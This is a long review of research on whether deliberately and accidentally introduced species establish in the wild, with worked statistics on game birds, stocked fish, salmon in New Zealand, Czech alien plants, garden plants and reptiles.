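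Most of the pheasants that replace each year's losses now come from game farms, and only about 15% of released birds survive to the end of the shooting season. *Repopulations and game*, an article in the Italian hunting magazine Caccia Passione, summarises an English study of how this has affected wild breeding. Until about 1990, the number of pheasants shot rose and fell with the summer survival of wild birds. After that the link disappeared, and the article concludes that farmed birds have replaced the wild population but do not breed well enough to sustain themselves.

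The lost link is weak evidence by itself, because if shooters release enough farmed birds, changes in wild numbers will hardly affect the total shot, even if the wild birds are breeding as well as before. The magazine also cites research from Tuscany, where hunters shot more pheasants in areas with more protected land, but the number shot was unrelated to the number of farmed birds released. This suggests that where people protect wild breeding, it can matter more than restocking.

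Without releases, Britain would almost certainly have far fewer pheasants. Some would probably remain, because wild birds bred well enough to support shooting before the large releases began. The species is therefore best described as established in Britain, but with a self-sustaining population much smaller than the number of birds people see.

Connecticut relies more completely on restocking for its pheasant hunting. Breining, writing for the American conservation group Pheasants Forever, reports that the state has stocked pheasants since the 1880s and still releases about 20,000 a year, usually only a day or two before hunting begins. Counting each of these recent releases as a failed introduction would be a mistake, because they are not attempts to establish the species.

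## Fish stocked in rivers and lakes

People have moved freshwater fish between countries to farm them, to stock waters for anglers, and to control mosquitoes and water weeds. These fish have established more often than songbirds or game birds. Even where nobody wanted a wild population, they established in more than half of the recorded cases.

### Wanted and unwanted wild populations

*Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions* (Ruesink, 2005) covers 1,424 cases from FishBase, an online encyclopaedia of fish. Each case is the first introduction of a species from one country to another. The fish established in 908 cases, or 64%. Ruesink separated the cases in which people wanted a wild population from those in which they farmed the fish or used it in some other way without that aim.

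| Purpose | Cases | Established | Did not establish | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People wanted a wild population | 506 | 384 | 122 | 76% |
| People farmed or used the fish without that aim | 918 | 524 | 394 | 57% |

The odds of establishing were 384 to 122 (3.15) for the wanted populations and 524 to 394 (1.33) for the others. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.4, where 1 would mean no difference. In terms of probability, the wanted fish were only about a third more likely to establish (76% compared with 57%). If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would be roughly 1.9 to 3.0. But the same popular species were introduced to many countries, so the real uncertainty is larger.

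People imported nearly all of these fish on purpose, including the ones they did not want in the wild. The study therefore compares two kinds of deliberate introduction, and its odds ratio does not measure the difference between deliberate and accidental ones. Both rates are far above the tens rule's 10%. If being chosen and cared for helps a species establish, it would have helped both groups.

Some of the gap may arise because farmed species must first escape. A carp that never leaves its pond can be recorded as a failure although it was never in the wild. Ruesink attributes the gap to propagule pressure, reasoning that people who want a wild population release more fish. That is plausible, but it is inferred from their purpose rather than from counts of fish. People who want a wild population probably also take more care to match the species to the water.

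Fish from small-bodied families and omnivores established more often, as did fish introduced to countries with many fish species found nowhere else. Success did not depend on the difference in latitude between the two countries. It also did not depend on the date of introduction, so people do not seem to have become better at introducing fish over time. Ruesink then tested the statistical model on 445 introductions that were not used to build it. Fish established in 40% of the introductions rated low-risk and 90% of those rated high-risk.

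In a later study, *Predicting establishment success for introduced freshwater fishes*, Bomford, Barry and Lawrence (2009) collected 1,189 successful and 489 failed introductions of 280 species, a success rate of 71%. When they looked more closely at 135 species introduced to ten countries, however, they found no correlation between the reason for introducing a fish and whether it established. Fish were more likely to establish if the climate was a good match or if they had established elsewhere.

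The two results may be compatible. People who want a wild population are likely to choose a fish that has already established in other countries, so purpose could matter mainly by affecting which species they choose. Bomford and colleagues' detailed analysis also covered fewer species and countries than their full data set, which would make a moderate effect harder to detect. Still, the odds ratio of 2.4 is less certain than it seems from Ruesink's large sample.

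### Trying the same fish in many countries

García-Berthou, Alcaraz and colleagues (2005), in *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe*, studied 123 aquatic species introduced into six European countries. On average, 63% established, almost the same as Ruesink's overall rate. Freshwater fish were the species people introduced most often. Some species became established across much of Europe because people had introduced them into more countries, but they were no better at establishing than the rest.

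Bomford and colleagues found the same advantage of repeated introductions worldwide. All 46 species that people had introduced to nine or more countries established in at least one. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, as the tens rule suggests, 39% of the species tried in exactly nine countries would have failed in all nine. The perfect record therefore reflects both many attempts and a chance per country well above 10%.

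Other FishBase records give rough establishment rates for two routes of introduction. Of 154 freshwater species that people introduced for fish farming, 90 (58%) established in at least one country, as did 70 of 126 species (56%) from the ornamental fish trade. Both figures are close to Ruesink's 57%, but they count each species once, however many countries it was introduced to. They also cannot confirm that populations people want do better, because FishBase has no matching figure for fish released for anglers.

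The largest recent data set, from *A Global Account of Established Non-Native Fish Species* (Haubrock, Novello and colleagues, 2025), lists 1,535 freshwater and marine species that have established outside their native range. Among those with a known route, 379 escaped from captivity, 136 came through canals or other corridors, 107 were deliberately released and 14 travelled as contaminants or stowaways. Success rates cannot be calculated from these counts because the data set leaves out species that were introduced but failed to establish. Escapes outnumber releases by more than three to one, but this could simply be because people keep many more species in tanks and ponds than they release.

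Haubrock and colleagues also count 486 species as intentional introductions and 160 as unintentional. Most of the 160 probably came through corridors without anyone carrying them. Only 14 species are known to have arrived as contaminants or stowaways, so there is very little evidence from fish about accidental transport.

### Populations that depend on stocking

FishBase's *The INTRODUCTIONS Table* explains that a species can count as established in the wild if it reproduces there, if people continuously stock it, or both. A fish that a hatchery restocks in a lake every spring can therefore count as established, although the restocking may be hiding its failure to maintain a population on its own, as it did with some game birds.

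The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) separated the two in an earlier review of 1,354 introductions of fish and other inland aquatic animals. FishBase's records grew out of the same collection.

| Outcome | Introductions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never established, disappeared or fate unknown | 298 | 22% |
| Does not breed in the wild, and people maintain it by artificial breeding or imports | 246 | 18% |
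| Established only in an unusual habitat, such as warm water from a power station | 13 | 1% |
| Established in low numbers or in isolated places | 440 | 32% |
| Established, then declined or disappeared | 36 | 3% |
| Became a significant or dominant part of the local fauna | 321 | 24% |

Adding the 440 and the 321 gives 761 populations that clearly maintained themselves, or 56%. Including the 246 that depended on people raises the rate to 74%. The definition of "established" can change the rate by 18 percentage points, about as much as the difference between Ruesink's two groups.

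It is hard to say which of those groups has its rate raised more by the loose definition. FAO found that people most often maintained farmed species, such as rainbow trout and Chinese carp, and species that control unwanted organisms. FishBase also lists an aquarium fish as introduced only if it has escaped and established, so aquarium fish that failed are missing, which raises the rate for unwanted populations. If Ruesink's data included many aquarium fish, the true gap between wanted and unwanted populations could be wider than the published gap.

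### Trout and salmon in Tasmania

The acclimatisation societies and colonial governments imported fish as well as songbirds, and they wanted Atlantic salmon most of all. Fish were easier to ship because they could travel as eggs. In January 1864 the *Norfolk* left England for Melbourne carrying about 90,000 salmon eggs and about 1,500 brown trout eggs in an ice-house. The eggs were for a new hatchery at Plenty, in Tasmania.

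According to The Hobart Magazine, about 30,000 eggs reached the hatchery alive 91 days after loading, and about 300 of these were trout. Morton Allport's 1870 account, *Introduction of Salmon into Tasmania*, gives the hatchery superintendent's estimate that about 3,000 salmon and 50 trout hatched. The trout estimate must be too low, because Allport also records that in January 1866 the staff released 38 trout into the River Plenty and put another 133 back in their pond. That winter, 14 captive females yielded about 4,050 eggs, and five pairs of the released trout built nests in the river.

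The salmon went to sea and did not come back, even after a second ship brought about 103,000 more eggs in 1866. *Trout and Salmon from England*, a history on the Salmon Ponds hatchery's website, says that staff released salmon several times without success, while the trout quickly spread through Tasmania's lakes and streams.

Only the trout established, although young salmon outnumbered young trout by at least ten to one and people cared more about the salmon. The two species travelled on the same ship, grew up in the same hatchery and went into the same river system, so few introductions come this close to a controlled comparison.

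### The same family in New Zealand

New Zealand received its first brown trout from Tasmania in 1867. *Introduced fish*, a paper published by the Royal Society of Tasmania, traces nearly all the brown trout that anglers now catch in New Zealand to the Tasmanian stock, though New Zealanders also imported trout eggs from Europe. They also tried at least seven other members of the salmon family. Te Ara gives the egg numbers for Atlantic salmon, whitefish and sockeye.

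| Fish | Main effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brown trout | About 64 million fish released by 1921 | Widespread and abundant |
| Rainbow trout | About 10 million fish released by 1921 by the Auckland society alone | Widespread and abundant |
| Chinook salmon | Small batches in the 1870s, then 2.1 million eggs in 1901–1907 | First attempt failed, second produced sea-run populations |
| Sockeye salmon | About 500,000 eggs in 1902 | Established in lakes, with no lasting sea run |
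| Atlantic salmon | About 5 million eggs in 24 attempts, 1864–1910 | Lake populations from the 1920s, now close to extinct or gone |
| Brook char | Many releases from the late 1870s | Mostly small fish in headwater streams |
| Lake trout | About 50,000 eggs in 1906 | One small population |
| Whitefish | Nearly 10 million eggs, 1876–1907 | Never established |

Seven of the eight species bred in the wild for decades, which would be a success rate of 88%. Atlantic salmon would count as a success in 1930 but probably as a failure today. The people who imported them wanted large salmon that returned from the sea, so they would have called them a failure at both times.

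The number of eggs does not explain which species did well. Among species with an egg count in the table, whitefish had the most eggs, yet they failed completely. The only lake trout population comes from fish that were on their way to Lake Kaniere when their water became too warm. The men carrying them tipped them into two nearby lakes to save them. More than a century later, lake trout still live in one of those lakes, although it seems too small and shallow for the species.

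### Why chinook returned from the sea

Chinook salmon, which New Zealanders call quinnat, come from the Pacific coast of North America. McDowall (1994), in *The Origins of New Zealand's Chinook Salmon, Oncorhynchus tshawytscha*, calls their introduction to New Zealand one of very few clearly successful transplants of a sea-run Pacific salmon anywhere. People had tried introducing Pacific salmon and their relatives to many countries, including Brazil and Nicaragua.

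The first chinook eggs reached New Zealand in 1875. They were meant for Napier but began to hatch at Auckland, so people released them in nearby rivers. Three more consignments followed by 1878. The societies divided these into small batches for many rivers, and few if any salmon came back.

The government's chief inspector of fisheries, Lake Ayson, thought that scattering the fish had been a mistake. He persuaded the government to build a hatchery on a tributary of the Waitaki River and put all the new fish into that one river system. Five shipments of 300,000 to 500,000 eggs arrived between 1901 and 1907. In 1907, between 300 and 400 salmon spawned in the last three kilometres of the tributary. Within a few years, salmon had spread by themselves to other rivers up the coast.

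Ayson changed several things at once, and the record doesn't show which mattered most. His success is often credited to propagule pressure, and releasing larger numbers in one place probably helped. But he also chose a river that resembled the salmon's home rivers, and he expected the ocean current at its mouth to carry fish north to other suitable rivers. In addition, his eggs came from salmon that enter rivers in autumn, whereas the fish of the 1870s came from a spring run.

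Chinook would probably have failed to establish if the government had stopped after the first shipment of 500,000 eggs. Hatchery workers were waiting for salmon from that shipment, but there is no sign that any returned in 1902, 1903 or 1904. McDowall thinks the run probably began with the second shipment, of 300,000 eggs, with help from later ones.

Once the species was in the country, establishing some populations took much less effort. *Quinnat Salmon* (Cunningham, 1966) traces the Clutha River stock to what appears to have been a single release in 1917, and the Lake Okarito stock to what appears to have been a single release in 1935.

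### Why Atlantic salmon did not

New Zealanders released Atlantic salmon from Britain, the Rhine and North America in many river systems. Cunningham's *Atlantic Salmon* (1966) reports that the fish established in only one, the Waiau system, which includes Lakes Te Anau and Manapouri. Ayson had concentrated the later releases there, as he had with chinook on the Waitaki. By 1930 a run of 1,000 to 2,000 salmon was spawning at Lake Te Anau.

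These salmon mostly stayed in fresh water and grew poorly. Te Ara gives their weight as about 2 kilograms, a quarter of the typical weight of salmon returning from the sea in Britain. The population was falling by the late 1950s, and by 1963 the species made up only 6% of the trout and salmon anglers caught in Lake Te Anau. Competition from rainbow trout, introduced to the same river system in the 1920s, is a reasonable explanation for the decline, but there is no direct evidence for it.

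Competition in the lake would not explain why the salmon failed to return from the sea. Stewart (1980), in *A history of migratory salmon acclimatization experiments*, considered whether ocean currents and gyres (large rotating systems of currents) affected the results in the Southern Hemisphere. A young salmon has to find food at sea and then return to a river, using instincts that evolved in a different ocean. If the currents carry it somewhere unsuitable, releasing more fish will not help much.

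This explanation also fits most of the other species. Brown trout can go to sea but do not have to, and sockeye and Atlantic salmon lasted longest where they could live their whole lives in lakes and rivers. Chinook are the exception. They go to sea and return, so the ocean off New Zealand suits at least one salmon species.

### What hatcheries and the law added

Hatcheries let people turn a few surviving imports into a local breeding stock. The 14 trout at Plenty produced more than twice as many eggs in one winter as the *Norfolk* had carried. In 1907 the Waitaki staff took 30,000 eggs from returning chinook. The songbird societies gained the same advantage once they could catch birds locally.

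Hatcheries also moved fish around the country faster than the fish would have spread on their own. But within a few years of their first release, brown trout were swimming along the coast and entering rivers that nobody had stocked, so many of the 64 million fish released by 1921 must have gone into waters where trout already lived or would soon have arrived. In the South Island, repeated releases of rainbow trout generally failed in river systems without large lakes.

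New Zealand's chinook needed little further stocking for a long time, which is the best evidence that they established. Fish & Game New Zealand (2020), the body that manages freshwater sport fishing, dates self-sustaining populations in several large rivers to 1915 and says that hatchery releases stopped soon afterwards. But according to Cunningham, large releases into the Waitaki continued until 1942. McDowall says that releases were minimal for many decades after the fish established, until large-scale stocking began again in the 1970s and 1980s.

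Dams and other changes have since reduced the runs, and hatcheries have done little to restore them. Holmes and Hayes, scientists at New Zealand's Cawthron Institute, note that costly releases of young chinook in North Canterbury give anglers only tens to hundreds of adult salmon a year. The Cawthron Institute (2018) found much better results in the lakes of the Eastern Region, where managers stock rainbow trout for anglers. This fishery succeeds without depending on the stocked fish to breed.

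New Zealand's sockeye salmon show the limits of hatcheries. The population came from a single introduction, and more than 18,000 fish joined the spawning run of 1979. A new dam then blocked the route to their spawning streams, and runs fell below 100 fish. *Spawning migrations and reproduction of landlocked sockeye salmon* reports that releasing hatchery-reared young failed to increase the runs. Sockeye later became abundant again in the reservoirs, possibly because farm runoff had added nutrients to the water.

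Legal protection probably had little effect on whether trout established in New Zealand. According to Te Ara, the country banned trout farming in 1973, after anglers had argued that farms would spread disease and that a legal market would encourage poaching. By then trout had been breeding in the country's rivers for about a century.

Some fish established without official support. From the 1960s, Stewart Smith, an English immigrant who missed the fishing of his childhood, secretly bred perch, tench and rudd in his Auckland garage and released them around the North Island, where he helped all three to establish. He released about 15,000 fish over several decades, including species that did not last, such as the orfe.

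## Garden plants, seed contaminants and stowaways

Plants have arrived by accident far more often than fish have, so deliberate and accidental introductions are easier to compare in plants. Gardeners, foresters and farmers have deliberately taken thousands of plant species abroad, and many others have spread as seeds carried in traded goods or on vehicles and people.

The most direct comparison of these routes comes from the Czech Republic, where botanists have recorded foreign plants in great detail. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* (Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl, 2011) assigned each of 1,007 species that arrived there after 1500 to the route or routes by which it came.

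### Four routes into the Czech Republic

People sowed or planted the released species directly in the wild, for purposes such as landscaping, forestry or beekeeping. The other groups are escapes from cultivation, contaminants and stowaways.

| Route | Species | Casual | Established but not invasive | Invasive | Share established, including invasive | Share invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
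| Release | 93 | 51 | 23 | 19 | 45% | 20% |
| Escape | 599 | 444 | 109 | 46 | 26% | 8% |
| Contaminant | 443 | 367 | 53 | 23 | 17% | 5% |
| Stowaway | 254 | 204 | 37 | 13 | 20% | 5% |

With the routes added together, 28% of deliberate introductions established, compared with 18% of accidental ones, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Both shares are well above the tens rule's 10%, although the accidental share is within the 5% to 20% range that Williamson allowed.

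Pyšek and colleagues used a G-test, which compares each count with the count expected if the route made no difference. Invasive species account for 101 of the 1,389 entries in the table, or about 7%, so we would expect about 7 of the 93 released species to be invasive. There were 19, which is very unlikely to be chance. Contaminants established less often than expected. The test did not show that escapes differed from expectation, but they make up 43% of the entries and so largely determine the expected counts. Comparing escapes directly with all accidental arrivals (26% against 18%) gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. Garden plants therefore have a modest advantage over accidental arrivals, while the small group of species that people planted in the wild has a much higher rate.

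More than 40% of the trees and shrubs in the data were released, compared with about 4% of the other plants, so roughly 56 of the 93 released species were woody. Contaminants were mostly annuals and grasses. Some of the difference between routes could therefore be due to the kinds of plant involved. Many of the released species had also been cultivated first, so people could see which ones grew well before planting them in the wild.

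The 1,389 entries exceed the 1,007 species because a species that came by several routes counts once under each. A plant that both escaped from gardens and arrived in grain adds the same success or failure to both rows. This tends to make the rows' success rates more similar, so the gap between purely deliberate and purely accidental species may be wider than the table shows. The G-test also assumes that entries are independent, which these are not, so its result is less certain than it looks.

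Species that arrived earlier have had longer to establish, and the deliberate introductions tended to come earlier. Escapes took about 147 years to reach half of their eventual number, and contaminants about 173. To check whether this affected the results, Pyšek and colleagues split the 664 species with a known date of first record in the wild into those found before and after 1900. The differences between routes did not change significantly. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because the split groups a plant first recorded in 1901 with one first recorded in 1990.

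The dates also depend on how closely botanists were searching. Records of contaminants rose steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, most likely because a new department at the Institute of Botany had begun to study plants of man-made habitats. Botanists who search these habitats closely will find more plants that appear once and vanish, which would lower the share of contaminants counted as established.

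### Accidental arrivals that succeed

Deliberately introduced plants seem to lose their advantage once they have established. Pyšek and colleagues divided the country into 679 map squares of about 12 by 11 kilometres and counted how many each species occupied. Accidental arrivals were as widespread as deliberate ones, both among established species and among invasive ones. They also grew in about as many kinds of habitat overall.

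Contaminants grew in more kinds of semi-natural habitat (places that people have altered less than fields and towns) than species introduced by other routes. Among established but non-invasive species, contaminants grew in 8.6 kinds on average, and species from the other routes grew in 3.9. For invasive species, the model's estimates at the time of arrival were 4.4 and 2.9, and the number rose over time at the same rate for every route. Habitat data were available for only 276 species, a much smaller sample than the one used for the establishment rates. Even so, protecting nature reserves requires attention to contaminants as well as garden plants.

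Pyšek and colleagues suggest that a plant introduced to a new country by accident is probably good at dispersing, and that the same traits help it spread after arrival. But stowaways had even less help on the way than contaminants, and they did not occupy more semi-natural habitats than escapes did, so dispersal ability can't be the whole explanation. Pyšek and colleagues add that traders distribute a commodity systematically across a country, which exposes its contaminants to many kinds of habitat. This second explanation fits the stowaways better.

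Selection could also produce the pattern without any difference in dispersal. If fewer accidental arrivals establish, those that do may be tougher on average than garden plants that established with help.

### Garden plants that never escaped

The Czech list includes only plants found growing outside cultivation, so the 26% is the success rate of garden plants that escaped, not of all garden plants.

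Like the counts of established fish, figures for the make-up of other countries' floras cannot give a success rate, because they cover only the species that established. Pyšek and colleagues cite Australia, where people had intentionally introduced more than 70% of the species that established between 1971 and 1995, and Florida, where the figure is 65%. They take these figures as a sign that the Czech pattern holds worldwide.

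Calculating an establishment rate for garden plants requires a list of what people grow, and *Dark side of the fence* (Pergl, Sádlo and colleagues, 2016) provides one for the Czech Republic. Between 2011 and 2013, eleven botanists recorded the ornamental plants in private gardens and public spaces at 174 sites, leaving out conifers and spring bulbs. They found 1,417 foreign kinds of plant, of which 996 had never escaped. Of the 421 that had, 261 were casual, 128 had established without becoming invasive, and 32 were invasive. About 30% of the foreign garden plants had therefore escaped, and 38% of those, or 11% of the total, had established.

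The 38% is higher than the 26% in the earlier study, probably because the survey covered only plants people grow now. Many of the casual escapes on the national list may come from plants that have gone out of fashion or were always rare in gardens.

Researchers in other countries have made similar lists from old books and catalogues:

- Kinlock, Dehnen-Schmutz and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction history mediates naturalization and invasiveness of cultivated plants*, started from John Loudon's *Hortus Britannicus* of 1850, which lists nearly every seed plant then known to have been introduced to Great Britain.
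- Maurel, Hanspach and colleagues, in *Introduction bias affects relationships between the characteristics of ornamental alien plants*, used a history of garden flowers in Germany.
- Pemberton and Liu (2007), in *Marketing time determines naturalization of horticultural plants in Florida*, used the catalogues of Florida's most important early nursery.
- Lavoie, Joly and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining naturalization and invasiveness*, used ten nineteenth-century catalogues from Québec. They also cite a count for Hawaii.

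| Plants counted | Number | Share established | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes found in the wild, Czech Republic | 599 | 26% | Pyšek and colleagues |
| Ornamentals growing in Czech gardens and public spaces | 1,417 | 11% | Pergl and colleagues |
| Plants introduced to Great Britain before 1850 | 17,396 | 5% | Kinlock and colleagues |
| Ornamentals cultivated in Hawaii, 1840–1999 | 7,866 | 5% | Lavoie and colleagues |
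| Plants on sale at one Florida nursery, 1886–1930 | 1,908 | 15% | Pemberton and Liu |
| Garden plants with a known introduction date, Germany | 435 | 18% | Maurel and colleagues |
| Outdoor ornamentals in Québec catalogues, 1817–1894 | 684 | 27% | Lavoie and colleagues |

The share of plants that establish tends to be low when the list is long. Loudon included greenhouse and heated "stove" house plants, which had almost no chance of surviving a British winter outdoors. Lavoie and colleagues excluded indoor plants from the start. Maurel and colleagues warn that their 18% is probably too high because their source includes few rare or recent introductions.

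A longer Czech list would have the same effect. The country's botanic gardens hold about 18,000 species, and about 16,000 of them turned up neither in the garden survey nor in the wild. Adding those 16,000 to the 1,417 would reduce the established share from 11% to about 1%. Many of the added species are tropical plants that live under glass, so 11% is the more useful figure for plants that people grow in their gardens.

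Ordinary garden plants establish much more often than the tens rule predicts, which is one in every hundred imported species. Only a list that includes greenhouse collections has a rate close to that.

The rates of 11% for garden plants, 17% for contaminants and 20% for stowaways do not show that accidental arrivals establish more easily, because the garden survey counts plants that never grew outside cultivation, whereas an accidental arrival is recorded only if somebody finds it growing. This difference can badly distort a comparison. *An Extensive Alien Plant Inventory from the Inhabited Areas of Galapagos*, which covers both cultivated and wild plants, reports that only 14% of ornamental species had established, compared with 96% of species with no use. Nobody plants a species with no use, so botanists would rarely find one unless it was already growing by itself.

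Accidental arrivals often fail unnoticed. *Seeds attached to refrigerated shipping containers represent a substantial risk* describes seeds on the air-intake grilles of containers at a port in the United States, and nobody counts how many such seeds die. The fairest comparison available is therefore between plants that have reached the same stage, growing outside cultivation. At that stage, 26% of escaped plants and 18% of accidental arrivals established.

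### Nursery sales and years on the market

Garden plants differ greatly in how many people grow them and for how long. If introduction effort matters, plants grown more widely and for longer should establish more often. Researchers can test this using old nursery catalogues.

Fertakos and Bradley (2024), in *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion*, studied ornamental plants sold by American nurseries. *Under pressure*, a summary of their work, reports that the study covered 11,408 species sold from 1719 to 1978. Species sold in more places, and for longer, were much more likely to have established. Sale at only eight nursery locations was enough for the difference to appear, and the modern trade sells the same plants at thousands of nurseries.

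*Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization* (Dawes, Bufford and Hulme, 2025) uses 29 New Zealand catalogues from the 1860s to the 1990s. Species that never established appeared in a median of two catalogues, established species in 4.5, and those that the government lists as environmental weeds in eight. About a third of the 956 species studied had established, but this isn't a success rate for garden plants in general, because Dawes and colleagues deliberately chose genera that contain known weeds.

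Their model, which also used the plants' traits, classified 83% of the species correctly. Its mistakes included the five established species that it rated least likely to establish, which had appeared in only one or two catalogues. Catalogues leave out plants that arrived in quantity by other means, such as the pines and acacias that foresters planted on a large scale.

In Florida, plants that had been on the market longer were much more likely to establish. Overall, 15% of the nursery's species established, compared with 70% of those on sale for 30 years or more. In Germany, Maurel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of time from that of the amount of planting. Plants grown in more botanic gardens were more likely to establish. Time since introduction had no direct effect, but plants that had been in the country longer were in more gardens. This suggests that years in cultivation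 help mainly because they allow more planting. Dawes and colleagues could not separate time from the amount of planting, because species that appeared in many catalogues had nearly always been on sale for many years.

Sales could predict establishment without causing it, because gardeners like plants that are easy to grow, and a plant that survives neglect in a garden will probably survive outside one. *The horticultural trade and ornamental plant invasions in Britain* (2007) reports that plants intolerant of low temperatures were less likely to escape, and in Québec cold-hardiness was the main factor in establishment. Nurseries in cold countries also have more reason to stock hardy plants than tender ones.

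Kinlock and colleagues addressed this objection by modelling both sets of factors together. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it accounted for which plants had established in Britain. Time since introduction alone scored 0.16. Adding the plants' characteristics raised the score to 0.29, and adding cultivation records instead raised it to 0.27. The model with all of these factors scored 0.36, so cultivation explains some of the variation that the measured characteristics do not. Cultivation also accounted for some apparent effects of biology. For example, long-lived herbs established more often than short-lived ones because more of them were on sale in modern nurseries.

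That last result calls for caution, because Kinlock and colleagues used nursery data from 2021 and all the plants had arrived before 1850. Many must have established before those nurseries existed. Presence in a modern catalogue probably means that a plant has long been popular, or that it is easy to grow in some way the model did not capture. In *A century of the ornamental plant trade*, Dehnen-Schmutz, Touza and colleagues avoided this problem by using historical catalogues, and they also found a link between a plant's presence on the British market and its success outside gardens.

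Researchers disagree about whether sales also help an established plant become invasive. Fertakos and Bradley found at most a weak effect. In New Zealand, Dawes and colleagues found that weeds had appeared in more catalogues, but their model was poor at predicting which established plants would become weeds. In Britain, by contrast, availability in nurseries predicted invasiveness better than any plant trait. However, only 31 of the British plants were invasive, and the studies define the word differently. The New Zealand list is based on harm to conservation land, while the British one is based on spread and abundance in natural or semi-natural habitats.

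### What planting does for a plant

A gardener prepares the soil, waters and feeds the plant, and removes its competitors, pests and diseases. Kinlock and colleagues point out that this protects a small population from bad luck. A few wild seedlings can all die in one dry spring, but the same plants in a watered bed survive to set seed. If the seeds that land outside the garden die that year, the bed will supply more the next, so the species gets repeated chances to establish in the wild even if none of the parent plants live there.

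Gardeners also replace plants that die, and they grow the same species in many places at once. Pergl and colleagues found each of the ten most common garden plants, including lavender, hostas and peonies, at at least 159 of their 174 sites. A species planted this widely is exposed to many soils and local climates, and one good site may be enough for it to establish. But about 40% of the plants in the survey grew at only one or two sites. The 11% success rate for Czech garden plants is therefore an average across a few species that are planted almost everywhere and many that are rarely grown.

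Plants with different uses show a similar contrast. *Economic use of plants is key to their naturalization success* (van Kleunen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) found that 41% of 11,685 plants with an economic use had established somewhere outside their native range, compared with 3.7% of all seed plants. Most plants without an economic use have probably never been moved outside their native range, so this comparison is better evidence of which species people move than of how well they do on arrival. Differences among the useful plants are more informative. About 69% of fodder plants, which farmers sow over large areas, had established, compared with 27% of plants that breeders keep as a source of genes for improving crops. Fodder plants also tend to grow fast, which would help them establish however widely they were sown.

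Cultivation can also change the plant. Rhododendron ponticum, now one of Britain's worst invasive shrubs, became hardy there through hybridisation and selection by growers. An untended plant would have had to adapt to the cold without that help.

*Two faces of parks*, a survey of Czech parks, found that relatively few invasive species escaped from them, and only in limited numbers, even though the parks grew many kinds of plant. Many of the invasive plants in the parks had come in from the surrounding town or countryside.

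Some accidental arrivals receive much the same care as the plants they travel with. Weeds sown with a crop can grow very densely and may develop and ripen at the same time as the crop. According to Sonkoly (2026), the ornamental trade can also spread large numbers of seeds from many species in the soil of potted plants. These seeds get the water and fertiliser meant for the potted plant.

Pyšek and colleagues argue that establishment becomes less likely as direct human help decreases, from release to escape to contaminant to stowaway. The first two steps fit their argument, but the last does not, since 17% of contaminants established compared with 20% of stowaways. The difference is small and could easily be due to chance. Help in a ploughed field may also do little for a weed's chances elsewhere, since the farmer harvests the crop and ploughs the field again.

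## Reptiles and amphibians, moved both on purpose and by accident

Many reptiles and amphibians have travelled between countries as stowaways, whereas hardly any fish are known to have done so. People have also imported reptiles and amphibians on purpose, as pets, as food and to eat pests. Kraus (2009) compiled published reports of both kinds of introduction into one database in *Alien Reptiles and Amphibians*, so we can compare deliberate and accidental routes using the same definition of success.

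### One database, two success rates

Kraus found reports of 5,745 introductions and grouped them into 2,141 records, each covering one species in one country, state or island. These introductions produced 1,060 established populations. The success rate is 50% per record, which is five times what the tens rule predicts, and 18% per introduction, which is within the rule's range.

The two rates differ because people often introduced the same species to the same place many times. Kraus counted at most one success per species per place, since reports rarely show which of several introductions worked. Every further introduction therefore lowers the rate per introduction, whether or not the animals survived. Pond sliders, American turtles popular as pets, account for 1,430 introductions, a quarter of the total.

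Mahoney, Beard and colleagues (2015) analysed the database's reptiles in *Introduction effort, climate matching and species traits as predictors of global establishment success*. They counted one species in one place as a single introduction, and 708 of 1,307 succeeded (54%). The table shows their counts beside the number of separate introductions, added up from Kraus's totals for each family.

| Group | Species-and-place records | Established | Share of records | Separate introductions | Share of introductions |
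|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizards | 627 | 444 | 71% | 1,243 | 36% |
| Turtles and tortoises | 330 | 143 | 43% | 2,546 | 6% |
| Snakes | 328 | 118 | 36% | 642 | 18% |
| Crocodilians | 22 | 3 | 14% | 52 | 6% |

Turtles look like moderately good colonists when success is counted per place, but very poor ones when it is counted per introduction. The rate per place better predicts whether a species will establish where people keep bringing it. The rate per introduction is closer to the chance that a particular escaped turtle will start a population, though slightly below it.

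Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) tested the tens rule in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, using records of species in particular places. Amphibians had established in 206 of 371 records (56%) and reptiles in 560 of 1,201 (47%). The rule predicts 10%, or about 37 and 120. The researchers report higher averages, 67% for amphibians and 62% for reptiles, presumably because they did not weight every record equally. Rates were lower in Europe and North America, where records are probably better, but still above 10%.

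### Six routes

Six routes account for most of the introductions in Kraus's database. They do not divide neatly into successful deliberate routes and unsuccessful accidental ones.

| Route | Example | Deliberate or accidental | Success per introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pest control | Cane toads released against sugar-cane beetles | Deliberate | Higher |
| Food | American bullfrogs | Deliberate | Higher |
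| Private release | Common toads in Ireland | Deliberate | Lower |
| Pet trade | Pond sliders | Deliberate | Lower |
| Nursery plants | Coqui frogs taken from Puerto Rico to Hawaii | Accidental | Higher |
| Other cargo | Tropical geckos | Accidental | Lower |

Kraus attributes the success of pest-control and food introductions to organisation. Many of these programmes had money, scientific staff and large numbers of animals to release together. A private owner who releases a few animals has none of these. Private releases of common toads, for example, failed in Great Britain, Ireland, Malta and New Zealand.

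Animals hidden in nursery plants get some of the same advantages by accident. They travel in suitable habitat, often in greater numbers than in other cargo. Shippers keep conditions mild and journeys short so that the plants survive, which can also help the animals and any weed seeds in the soil. The plants also tend to go to places with a similar climate. Introductions in other cargo succeeded less than half as often as those in nursery plants.

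The coqui, a small, very loud frog, reached Hawaii this way in the late 1980s or early 1990s. Kraus (2007) reports in *Using Pathway Analysis to Inform Prevention Strategies for Alien Reptiles and Amphibians* that it had infested more than 5,000 acres of Hawaii Island by 2006. *Understanding the environmental and social risks from the international trade in ornamental plants* reports that potted olive trees from Italy and Spain have also carried lizards, geckos and snakes to other countries.

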